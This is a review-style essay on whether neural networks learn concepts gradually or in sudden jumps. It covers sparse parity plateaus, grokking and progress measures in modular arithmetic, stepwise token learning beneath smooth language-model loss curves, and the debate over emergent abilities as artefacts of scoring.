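At time 0.9, the three relevant weights are ten times as large as any other, so anyone inspecting them could name the relevant bits. But the network still gets 49% of its answers wrong, because in each block 999 small contributions together outweigh the one large one. Barak and colleagues proved that for k of at least 3, the share of the run spent above 49% error approaches 100% as the blocks grow.

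Barak and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks search at random. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n that depends on k, which is far too few for a blind search through all possible weights. A random search through sets of k bits could be that fast, but it would be more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any later one. In a million runs, no network finished much sooner than was typical. The finishing time also depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples the network saw, whereas luck during the run would matter a great deal in a random search. The largest change in any weight since the start also grew steadily during the plateau.

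The special network has multiplication built in, so it only has to learn which bits matter. An ordinary network also has to learn to combine them. A defender of the first view can say that a network that has found the relevant bits does not yet have the concept of their parity. But learning parity does not require a plateau either. In two of the designs, both wide networks with polynomial units, the error fell in a straight line from the start.

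### What happens during grokking

Grokking is a harder case for anyone who relies on the curves, because the network has already fitted its training data and the training loss makes it look as if there is little left to learn. In the first report of grokking, Power and colleagues trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on division modulo 97. They gave it each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had no digits to work with. Test accuracy took about a thousand times as many steps as training accuracy to become nearly perfect.

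The wait depended heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network trained on between 25% and 30% of the table. Within that range, each one-point reduction increased the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data changed little. With much more data, the training and test curves rose nearly together. Power and colleagues could not say what the network was doing during the wait.

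For modular addition, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found out by taking a trained network apart. They had trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turned out to use trigonometry:

1. It converts each number a into a rotation through k·a/113 of a full turn, for some whole number k called the frequency. It stores the rotation as a sine and a cosine.
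2. It combines the rotations for a and b with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y and the matching one for sines. The result is the rotation for a + b.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is right and lower otherwise.
4. It adds up the scores for several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The method needs no separate step for wrapping around, because a full turn leads back to the start. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 70 becomes 980/113 of a turn, or eight full turns and 76/113. The number 60 becomes seven full turns and 49/113. The two fractions add up to 125/113, or one full turn and 12/113. The answer 17 becomes 238/113, or two full turns and 12/113, which is the same angle.

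One frequency is not enough, because the wrong answer 25 is off by only 1/113 of a turn and scores 0.998. This network used five frequencies. If all five are weighted equally, the scores are as follows.

| Frequency | Score for 17 (right) | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
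| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by changing the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, and removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

They then calculated two quantities at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those five frequencies are removed. A network that has only memorised its training pairs hardly uses these frequencies, so excluded loss stays low until the network starts to rely on the trigonometric method. Both quantities are progress measures, which change steadily while the ordinary curves are flat. These two measures divide the run into three phases.

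| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation, here the trigonometric method. The jump on the test set comes in the last phase, after the circuit has formed. Nanda and colleagues attribute it to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Once the circuit can solve the task without the memorised answers, weight decay removes them.

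A calculation shows why the test set might not reveal the circuit sooner. Suppose that on an unseen pair the circuit adds 5 points to the right answer, while leftovers of memorisation add 8 points to a wrong one, so the network answers wrongly. On a training pair both add to the right answer, so the network answers correctly. If weight decay then cuts the 8 points to 4, the network gets the unseen pair right, although the circuit has not improved. If this happens on most unseen pairs at about the same time, test accuracy jumps.

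The rise in excluded loss is the strongest part of this evidence. It means the network's answers on the training pairs already depended on the frequencies of the general method thousands of epochs before the jump. But the circuit was not finished by epoch 9,400, since restricted loss kept falling during cleanup. Its curve also bends where the jump begins, so part of the improvement in the method came with the jump.

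Cleanup also cannot explain every jump on this task. When Nanda and colleagues gave a network enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after a number of epochs. Memorised answers hiding a general method can't explain that delay. If the learning was gradual, something like the slow amplification in sparse parity must have hidden it.

### From clock arithmetic to shuffles

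Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis to other mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. Each shuffle can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. Mathematicians call this a representation, and the rotations in modular addition are a simple case. Chughtai and colleagues trained two types of network on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found that all the networks used representations in this way.

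In the main run on shuffles, the network used two representations. The first, a concept from group theory called the sign, records only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. The second uses 4 × 4 matrices. The network learned the sign around epoch 250 and the second representation around epoch 50,000. For almost 50,000 epochs, accuracy could barely reflect that the network had learned the sign, because knowing the sign of the right answer still leaves 60 possible shuffles, which limits accuracy to 1 in 60.

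Restricted and excluded loss again divided the run into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, and the jump on the test set came during cleanup. But the phases overlapped, and restricted loss had only started to fall by the end of circuit formation. Each representation also appeared suddenly in the network's weights. So the internal change came before the jump in accuracy, but it was not the steady growth that the second view predicts. In another run, test performance improved in two separate jumps because the network learned different representations at different times, which is closer to what the first view predicts.

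The representations a network learned, their number, and the order in which it learned them varied with the seed. A researcher who understands how one network works therefore knows what kind of circuit to look for in the next one, but not which circuits of that kind it learned.

### Why the wait is so long

Two competing explanations of grokking differ on whether the general method exists during the plateau. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, think it does. They assume that the network learns a memorising circuit quickly and a general one slowly. The general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it gradually shifts strength from the memorising circuit to the general one.

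The size of the training set determines which circuit is more efficient. Each new example makes memorisation less efficient but doesn't affect a general rule, which already covers it. There should therefore be a critical size below which memorisation is more efficient. Varma and colleagues drew two odd predictions from this and confirmed both. When a network that has already grokked continues training on a set well below the critical size, its test accuracy collapses again. Near the critical size, a network can make a delayed jump in test accuracy that stops partway, in one case at 83%. Because nobody had reported either behaviour before, these results support the account more strongly than a fit to known curves would.

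However, grokking does not require weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in the million-step run that made grokking famous, because they wanted to show how late generalisation could come. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew larger overall. They think the network at first barely changes its features, the quantities it computes from the input, and only recombines them. This "lazy" training can be enough to fit the training examples. In their view, the network generalises when it later starts to change the features.

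To test this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. A large constant lets the output change a lot while the features barely change, which makes training lazier. Larger constants lengthened the delay, and a small enough one removed it, even in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large starting weights also make training lazier, which matters for the sceptics' case.

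These explanations may be compatible. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analysed training with a small amount of weight decay and found that the network first moves quickly to near the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards solutions with smaller weights that still fit the training data. Weight decay can then start or speed up the change of features. But Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, describe the causal role of weight size as unclear.

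The difference matters for dating concepts. If a general circuit grows beside the memorising one, the concept is present before the jump and the test curve shows it late. If the network keeps its old features for most of the plateau, the useful ones may form only shortly before the test loss falls, or as it falls. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the useful feature can nearly reach its final strength while leftovers from fitting the training set still hold test accuracy down. It also warns that similar curves can have different causes, so one confirmed case does not settle the others.

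Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, show that the plateau is not uniform, whatever its cause. They trained networks to tell whether two numbers have the same parity. They copied the network at many points on the plateau, changed each copy's weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it and recorded when the copy generalised. In one run, these changes had no consistent effect before about epoch 5,000. After about epoch 5,500, increasing weight decay made generalisation come earlier and reducing it made generalisation come later, in proportion to the size of the change. At that point, test accuracy was still at chance and the overall size of the weights had barely changed.

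The network's response to training had changed thousands of epochs before the test curve did. This shows that its later course had become more settled, but not that it had learned half of the concept. The runs were also unusual, since only 105 of the 1,000 that Lin and Wang started on this task had a long plateau and a single sharp rise to at least 95% accuracy. Lin and Wang analysed the first 30 of those 105. They found a similar pattern on sparse parity and modular addition.

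### A proof that features can come first

Most of this evidence comes from particular training runs, but Akash Kumar's *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, a network learns exactly the right features while its loss is on a plateau, and the loss falls only later.

The task resembles sparse parity, but with continuous numbers instead of bits. The input has p random coordinates, and the right answer depends on only r directions in that space. A network with one hidden layer has to learn the answer. To see which directions its output depends on, one can nudge each input in every direction, measure how much the output changes, and average over all inputs. At the start, the output depends equally on all p directions.

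The theorem applies if r is at least 2, p is at least 64r and p − r is at least 400, so the smallest case has 2 relevant directions among 402. It describes a run with three successive stages:

- During the plateau, the loss stays within 1% of its starting value.
- At some point on the plateau, the r directions that matter most to the network's output are exactly the r relevant ones.
- After the plateau, the loss falls by an amount equal to at least 3% of the variance of the right answers.

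The plateau can last arbitrarily long if the head scale is small enough. The head is the final step that turns the hidden units into an output, and the head scale is the number it multiplies by. In this model the head stays fixed. When its scale is tiny, changes in the hidden units barely affect the output, so the loss can't fall much until the hidden weights have become very large.

The explanation also depends on the training method. With ordinary gradient descent, a tiny head would also make the hidden weights change slowly. Akash Kumar used an idealised version of Muon, a recent method in which the size of a step does not depend on the size of the gradient, so the hidden weights keep moving at full speed. The theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network and unlimited data. It therefore proves that a network can learn features before its loss falls, but not that this is usual. It also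 does not apply directly to grokking, since there is no training set to memorise.

Experiments with ordinary-sized networks and limited data gave a similar but less tidy result. In 33 versions of the task, the loss oscillated without a lasting fall for thousands of steps while the network's features were aligned with the relevant directions or becoming more aligned. In the six cleanest cases, discarding the other directions and refitting the head would have cut the loss to between a fifth and an eleventh of its value, so the features were useful. But in three cases with 16 or more relevant directions, the network missed at least one. In deeper networks, Akash Kumar could restore a plateau by freezing every layer after the first, and end it by unfreezing them, while the first layer kept learning relevant features. In these networks, the effect disappeared with the usual approximate form of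 Muon.

### Dating a concept in hindsight

The main objection to this view is that researchers find the hidden progress in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss at epoch 5,000 only because they had already identified the five frequencies in the finished network. Training with another seed can lead to different frequencies.

Such a measure is of little use while a network is still training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot predict when a jump will come. On Lin and Wang's even-or-odd task, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did.

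A date found in hindsight can still be correct, but the method makes it easy to see progress where there is none. For instance, the distance between a network's current weights and its final ones always ends at zero, whatever the network learned. Restricted loss has a milder form of this problem. The five frequencies are the ones that work in the finished network, so restricted loss had to be low at the end, but it did not have to start falling thousands of epochs before the jump. The choice of frequencies also did not guarantee that excluded loss would rise so early, since this required the network to depend on them at the time.

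Different measures also place the learning of the concept at different points in the same run. Nanda and colleagues calculated how far the network's weights had concentrated on a few frequencies, and this rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was falling. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, propose a simpler quantity, the average distance between the network's internal codes for successive numbers. It changes almost exactly in step with test loss, so if it is taken as the sign of the concept, the test curve isn't late. Gu and colleagues complain that nobody had explained why earlier measures work, and they argue that several of them indirectly track how evenly the number codes are spaced. Full accuracy requires more than even spacing, because it also depends on which pairs the training set contains.

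The objection is weaker against measures that do not rely on the finished network. Barak and colleagues' measure for sparse parity compares the current weights only with the starting ones, and they chose it because their theory implied that the first gradients already favour the relevant bits. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026), which also studies how features form during a plateau, compares those features with the known solution to the task rather than with the network's final state. This comparison still requires knowing the solution in advance, which is easy for parity and impossible for a problem like Boyd's conjectures.

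*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) goes further, with measures that need no knowledge of the task's structure. They reveal hidden progress on sparse parity, modular addition and other group operations, but they are harder to interpret than restricted loss, which is based on a specific method of adding numbers. They can show that a network is learning something during a plateau, but identifying the concept takes further work.

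## The view that averaging hides most concepts

A large language model's loss usually falls smoothly during training, with no obvious plateaus or jumps. If every new concept showed up as a jump in the loss, the model would seem to learn hardly any concepts. Supporters of a third view think the model learns in a great many small jumps, which don't show in the loss curve because it averages over all the examples.

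Psychologists found the same problem in animals. Suppose ten rats each switch overnight from guessing, at 50%, to a perfect score, one rat per night. The group average rises by a steady five points a day, although no rat learned gradually. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces warnings about such averages back to the 1930s. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, which discusses how people and animals learn to sort things by a rule, the psychologist Estes later pointed out that infinitely many kinds of individual curve can produce the same average. A smooth average is therefore compatible with sudden learning but is not evidence that it occurred.

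### How a hundred drops add up to a straight line

Suppose a loss falls from about 1 to 0 over 100,000 steps in 100 equal drops. Each drop is a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve of logistic growth:

L(t) = Σ 0.01 · [1 − σ((t − τᵢ)/w)], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here τᵢ is the midpoint of drop i, and consecutive midpoints are 1,000 steps apart. With w = 455, each drop takes 2,000 steps to go from 10% to 90% complete, so consecutive drops overlap. Except near the start and end of the run, the slope of the total stays within half a percent of its average, so the curve looks straight on a graph.

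The drops become visible if they are few and large, or if many of them happen at the same time. The table compares how far the loss falls in two stretches of 4,000 steps.

| Arrangement of the drops | Fall from step 40,000 to 44,000 | Fall from step 48,000 to 52,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drops of 0.01, evenly spread | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 80 drops of 0.01 evenly spread, 20 more all at step 50,000 | 0.032 | 0.227 |
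| 5 drops of 0.2, evenly spread | 0.000 | 0.195 |

A single drop of 0.2 at step 50,000 would look exactly like 20 simultaneous smaller drops that total 0.2, so a visible drop could be one large change or many small ones.

The loss of a language model does not fall in a straight line. It falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, roughly as a power of the training time. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed that small drops can add up to this shape too. They assumed that a network learns separate skills in order of how often the data require them, and that the k-th most common skill matters for a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1). If each skill lowers the loss equally on the examples that need it, the loss still to be removed after n skills is proportional to n^−α. If a skill that is half as common also takes twice as long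 to learn, then after S steps

remaining loss ∝ S^(−α/(α+1)).

For α = 0.4, training ten times as long roughly halves the remaining loss.

Michaud and colleagues tested this view on a task made of 500 sparse parity problems. Each problem had its own three relevant bits out of 100, and extra input bits showed which problem to solve. Some problems were far more common than others. The loss on each problem stayed on a plateau and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, and the overall loss fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law. The experiment shows that averaging can hide such drops, but because the task was built from 500 separate problems, it doesn't show whether ordinary text is made of similar pieces.

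### The conjecture that phase changes are everywhere

In 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum conjectured that "phase changes are everywhere", a phase change being a rapid qualitative change in what a network does or how it works inside. They reasoned that each part of a circuit develops slowly while the other parts are weak, as in a two-layer linear network, so the circuit forms slowly at first and then quickly. They suggested that a large model's total loss looks smooth because it averages over the effects of many circuits that form at different times. Their evidence came from small tasks. When a network learned to add five-digit numbers, for instance, the loss on each of the six digits of the answer dropped separately. They presented the extension to large models as speculation.

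Researchers can measure a language model's loss on each token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained the same 124-million-weight model five times with different seeds and tracked its loss on a million tokens it had not seen in training. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on many individual tokens had sudden drops and rises. These fluctuations were not just noise, because a token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. The rises count against reading each drop as a concept acquired for good, since a model can get worse again at predicting a token it had learned.

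Single tokens were also less simple than the 500 parity problems. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes rather than at just one. They call such tokens polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. Predicting the next word in a conversation between physicists, for example, may require grammar, vocabulary and some physics. If so, even the loss on a single token is an average that can hide several steps. Michaud and colleagues concede that the evidence also fits the simpler explanation that learning is gradual.

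### Splitting the loss on a single digit

Adding numbers by hand is a clear example of one answer that needs two skills. In 457 + 268 = 725, the middle digit requires adding 5 and 6 to get 11, then adding the 1 carried from 7 + 8. A network that can add digits but not carry would write 1 instead of 2.

To separate such skills, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by direction of movement. A direction here is a recipe for changing all the network's weights together in fixed proportions. Their method, POLCA, has four steps:

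1. Record the loss on every output digit separately at closely spaced checkpoints.
2. At regular intervals, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, at right angles to the directions already found. Discard directions along which the average loss rises over the run, because the weights mostly swing back and forth along them.
3. Between each checkpoint and the next, estimate how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each digit.
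4. Add up these changes over time, which gives every digit one curve per direction. For each direction, group the digits whose curves have a similar shape.

The estimate in step 3 is

change in loss ≈ g·m + ½·λ·m²,

where m is the distance the weights moved along the direction, g is the slope of the loss on that digit along it, and λ is the curvature. If the weights move by 0.1 where the slope is −0.5 and the curvature is 2, the loss on that digit changes by −0.05 + 0.01 = −0.04. Measuring λ for every digit would take too much computation, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the average curvature.

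They trained a transformer with 9 million weights to add two three-digit numbers, collected 50 directions, and followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 test sums. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, because the network learned the positions at different times, but did not separate digits that receive a carry from those that do not. The table compares ways of grouping. A group counts as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves bend most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss has flattened.

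| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change due to single weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss change along random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Loss change along high-curvature directions | 97% | 35.5% |

The result for carrying is impressive. With random digits, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so the best group from the ordinary loss is hardly better than random selection. The group with 97% carries also contained about three quarters of all carries, not counting digits that the grouping algorithm had excluded as outliers. The algorithm had no information about carries, which Kangaslahti and colleagues calculated separately from the sums.

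Some of the advantage comes from having more attempts. The ordinary loss gives one set of groups, while 50 directions give up to 50 sets, and the table reports the best group in any of them. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the settings of the grouping algorithm to work well on this task. The random directions are a useful control because they had the same advantages, and they came close with 90%. Splitting the loss therefore seems to matter much more for finding carries than choosing special directions.

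The figure for hidden breakthroughs depends heavily on the choice of direction, falling from 35.5% to 3% when the direction changes, so 35.5% is not an estimate of how many of the network's concepts the loss curve hides. The definition of a breakthrough is also loose. Every curve bends most sharply somewhere, even without a sudden drop, so the count is evidence that changes came late but not that they were abrupt. The zero for ordinary loss is close to guaranteed, because step 1,000 was chosen as the point where that loss flattens out.

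### Grammar in Wikipedia articles

Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a model with 40 million weights they had trained on English Wikipedia. Language has no answer key, so they looked for grammatical patterns in the groups. A program tagged each token and the three before it with their parts of speech. A group received a simple label if one or two tags covered at least 70% of its members at some position, as in "the token after a punctuation mark". The researchers refined the labels by hand after reading the ten most typical examples.

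The analysis excluded 4 of 30 directions because the average loss rose along them. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one group with a simple label. One group consisted of places where the next word is "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, two groups moved in opposite ways. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained similar-looking phrases that do not, such as items in a list. Grouping by ordinary loss revealed only one fairly simple skill, continuing a noun split into several tokens, and it showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

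This is weaker evidence than the carries. Each group could receive a label at any of four positions, and nouns and punctuation are common, so some groups might have passed by chance. Testing random groups of tokens would show how many of the 22 successes to expect by chance.

The method is also hard to scale up, because finding directions of high curvature takes a lot of computation and the curves require many checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question. One direction may combine several concepts, and a concept may not lie along a single fixed direction throughout training.

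### Steps beneath a smooth scaling law

A study from June 2026 looked for steps in much larger models without splitting the loss by direction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They fitted a sigmoid to the loss on each test token:

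loss at time t ≈ final level + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))].

Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ is its midpoint, called the learning time. Δ can be negative because the loss on some tokens rises.

The loss on a given token tended to drop at similar times and in similar ways in three runs with different seeds. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned late, roughly following a power law. When the researchers lined up the drops by their midpoints, the typical shape was much the same for early and late tokens. From this shape and the distribution of learning times, they could reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell at each point in training. The same approach worked in more than 100 further runs that varied the amount of data or the size of the model, with up to about 6 billion weights.

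They also tested the idea on a task whose difficulty they could control. They trained a small transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with lengths from 1 to 10. When all lengths were equally common, the network learned short expressions first and long ones last, and the overall loss fell almost in a straight line, as in the example of the hundred evenly spread drops.

Wang and colleagues also used learning times to speed up training. They measured the times in one run, then gave extra weight to passages with many tokens whose loss was about to drop. The test loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. A similar change on the arithmetic task made the loss on examples drop earlier but not more steeply. This supports treating the drop as a unit whose timing can shift while its shape stays the same.

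Estes's warning also applies to the reconstruction of the overall loss. Many sets of individual curves would give the same total, so a good match with the total cannot show that the individual curves are steps. A sigmoid with a small λ also fits a slow decline. The evidence for steps comes from the curves of single tokens, which are noisy, and from their similarity between runs.

There is also a rival explanation of the smooth curve that needs no steps at all. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, start from the last stage of a language model, which turns a score for each possible token into a probability. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model needs large differences between scores. Suppose the scores already have the right proportions and only their overall scale β has to grow. In the relevant range, the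 remaining loss is proportional to 1/β, and its slope to 1/β². Training follows the slope, so

dβ/dt ∝ 1/β², which gives β ∝ t^(1/3) and a remaining loss ∝ t^(−1/3).

Training eight times as long halves the remaining loss, even though the network learns no new skill at any point. Liu and colleagues found exponents close to 1/3, which correspond to this rate, in the later training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. In Pythia, however, the spread of the scores stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate, a case their solved equations do not cover.

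Wang and colleagues argue that the smooth curve is not mainly a product of the training process, because runs with different seeds agree on when the loss on each token drops. This is evidence against random noise as the cause, but not against the slow growth of β, which isn't random and would be the same in every run. The straight line on the arithmetic task is better evidence against this explanation, since that network also turned scores into probabilities and its loss still followed the mix of difficulties. Slow growth of the scores also doesn't obviously explain why the loss on some tokens drops much later than on others. Both averaging and the slow growth of β may shape the loss of a real model.

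A smooth overall loss is therefore very weak evidence that a large model learned gradually. The model could learn a rare skill quite suddenly while the overall loss hardly changed. Researchers can look for such changes by saving the loss on individual test tokens at each checkpoint, which they already compute to get the average.

### Examples that improve together

Even if the steps are real, connecting them to concepts requires a further inference. Kangaslahti and colleagues assume that examples whose loss changes at the same time and along the same direction probably rely on the same breakthrough. But the loss on two tokens can fall together for other reasons. If two unrelated technical terms are equally rare in the training data, a model may learn both around step 40,000 simply because it has by then seen each often enough.

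The large study's own results suggest that this happens. Wang and colleagues found that loss drops earlier on common tokens than on rare ones, earlier on tokens in books and general web text than on tokens in code, and later on tokens that take a longer stretch of preceding text to predict. They see learning time as the deeper quantity that explains why such rules of thumb work, but a sceptic can argue that frequency and difficulty explain the learning times.

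Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, give the sceptic more support. They examined over 1,400 checkpoints of models with three designs and up to 12 billion weights. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the context. All the models first matched the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer sequences. Chang and colleagues saw the same progression, and their models matched single-word frequencies most closely around step 1,000 of a million.

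A model that has learned a rule of grammar will often give the same probabilities as a table of common word sequences, because the sequences follow the grammar. Matching the table therefore does not rule out that the model has learned a concept, but it makes the timing of a drop in loss weak evidence for any particular concept. Repeating the run with other seeds does not strengthen this evidence, because word frequencies are the same in every run.

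This problem affects some results more than others. The carry result is the least affected, partly by luck, because digits with and without a carry are about equally common and have similar ordinary loss curves. Neither frequency nor overall difficulty easily explains why POLCA separates them. On Wikipedia, the group of places for "to" and "from" is more doubtful, since these are among the most common words in English. The two groups of noun phrases that moved in opposite ways are harder to explain by frequency, because they look so similar on the surface.

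Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well, putting two tokens together if training on either would change the model's weights in a similar way. One group consisted of places where the model continued a numbered sequence. The next number differed from case to case, so its tokens shared a rule and not just an answer. Within most groups, however, the model predicted the same token every time, usually for a recognisable reason. This method finds shared skills in a trained model but can't show when the model learned them.

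Wang and colleagues sorted tokens by source, frequency and length of context, but not by concept. Their results support the claim that language models learn many tokens in steps, but don't show how many of those steps involve a concept. A direct test would match each token that depends on a known rule, such as subject-verb agreement, with one that does not depend on the rule but is equally common and equally predictable from the few words before it. If the losses on the rule-dependent tokens still dropped together and those on the matched tokens did not, frequency could not be the reason. None of these language studies made that comparison.

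## The view that a sudden jump need not involve a concept

The three views so far all connect jumps with concepts, although they disagree about the timing and number of jumps. Sceptics doubt this connection, arguing that a curve can jump because of how researchers score the answers, how they train the network, or which run they show. The choice of run matters because seeds can split networks into two distinct groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports such a split for addition, even under a continuous measure of error.

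### All-or-nothing scores

A long answer counts as right only if every part of it is right. Suppose a model writes ten-token answers and has the same chance p of getting each token right, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The loss column is based on the assumption that p is also the probability the model gives to the right token.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
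|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

By the second row, the loss has completed more than two thirds of its fall, but the model gets only 11% of its answers right. Accuracy then climbs to 90% while the loss falls by another 0.21.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to dispute the claim that language models have "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones suddenly show. They had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The ability to give four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly in larger models when they counted only fully correct answers, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the wrong tokens in the same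 answers.

A larger test also changed the results, because small models that had seemed unable to do the task got a few answers right. The model in the table's first row gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained image networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed to have a new ability. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

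These results compare models of different sizes. Each point on the curves is a separate, fully trained model, so the curves don't directly show when any network learned anything. The same arithmetic would apply during training, since p¹⁰ depends only on p. But it can explain a jump only if the answer has several tokens. Charton's base-1000 network answers a GCD of 3 with a plus sign and a single digit, and the networks that learn modular addition or sparse parity output a single symbol. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, and they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

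### When continuous measures jump too

Some jumps remain under a continuous measure such as cross-entropy loss, so the scoring does not explain all of them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), one of the works that Schaeffer and colleagues disputed, had already compared the two kinds of measure. On three tasks that require a written answer, including unscrambling words, the loss and the error rate began to fall faster at the same model size. On three classification tasks, the loss kept improving while accuracy was still close to chance, which fits the scoring explanation.

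Better evidence about changes during training comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which follows models through their checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it measures the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three measures improved only once the model's loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain level, so changing the measure did not remove the turning point. But a model that has just learned to answer exam questions with the letter of an option might improve on every subject at once without learning anything new about any of them.

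Continuous measures can also hide a real change. If the right answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises Schaeffer and colleagues' substitute measures, and lists modular arithmetic among the tasks on which performance still changes abruptly. It also questions the "emergence score" they used to search BIG-Bench, which divides the total improvement by the median step between one model size and the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which was too low to count as emergent despite the 70-point jump at the end.

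The scoring can't explain grokking on modular addition either, since Nanda and colleagues saw the test loss itself drop suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) extends this reply to language, reporting simultaneous sudden changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These are unlikely to be an artefact of one score, but a change in how the model is being trained could also cause them.

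### Jumps that come from the training recipe

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. If it is high, they can repeatedly overshoot the bottom of a steep valley in the loss and land on the opposite slope. In a valley with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 1.99, the factor is −0.99, and 82% of the distance remains after 20 steps. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth changes the factor to 0.80, and 20 steps then remove about 99% of the distance. The loss drops suddenly, but only because the network has settled into a valley it was already in.

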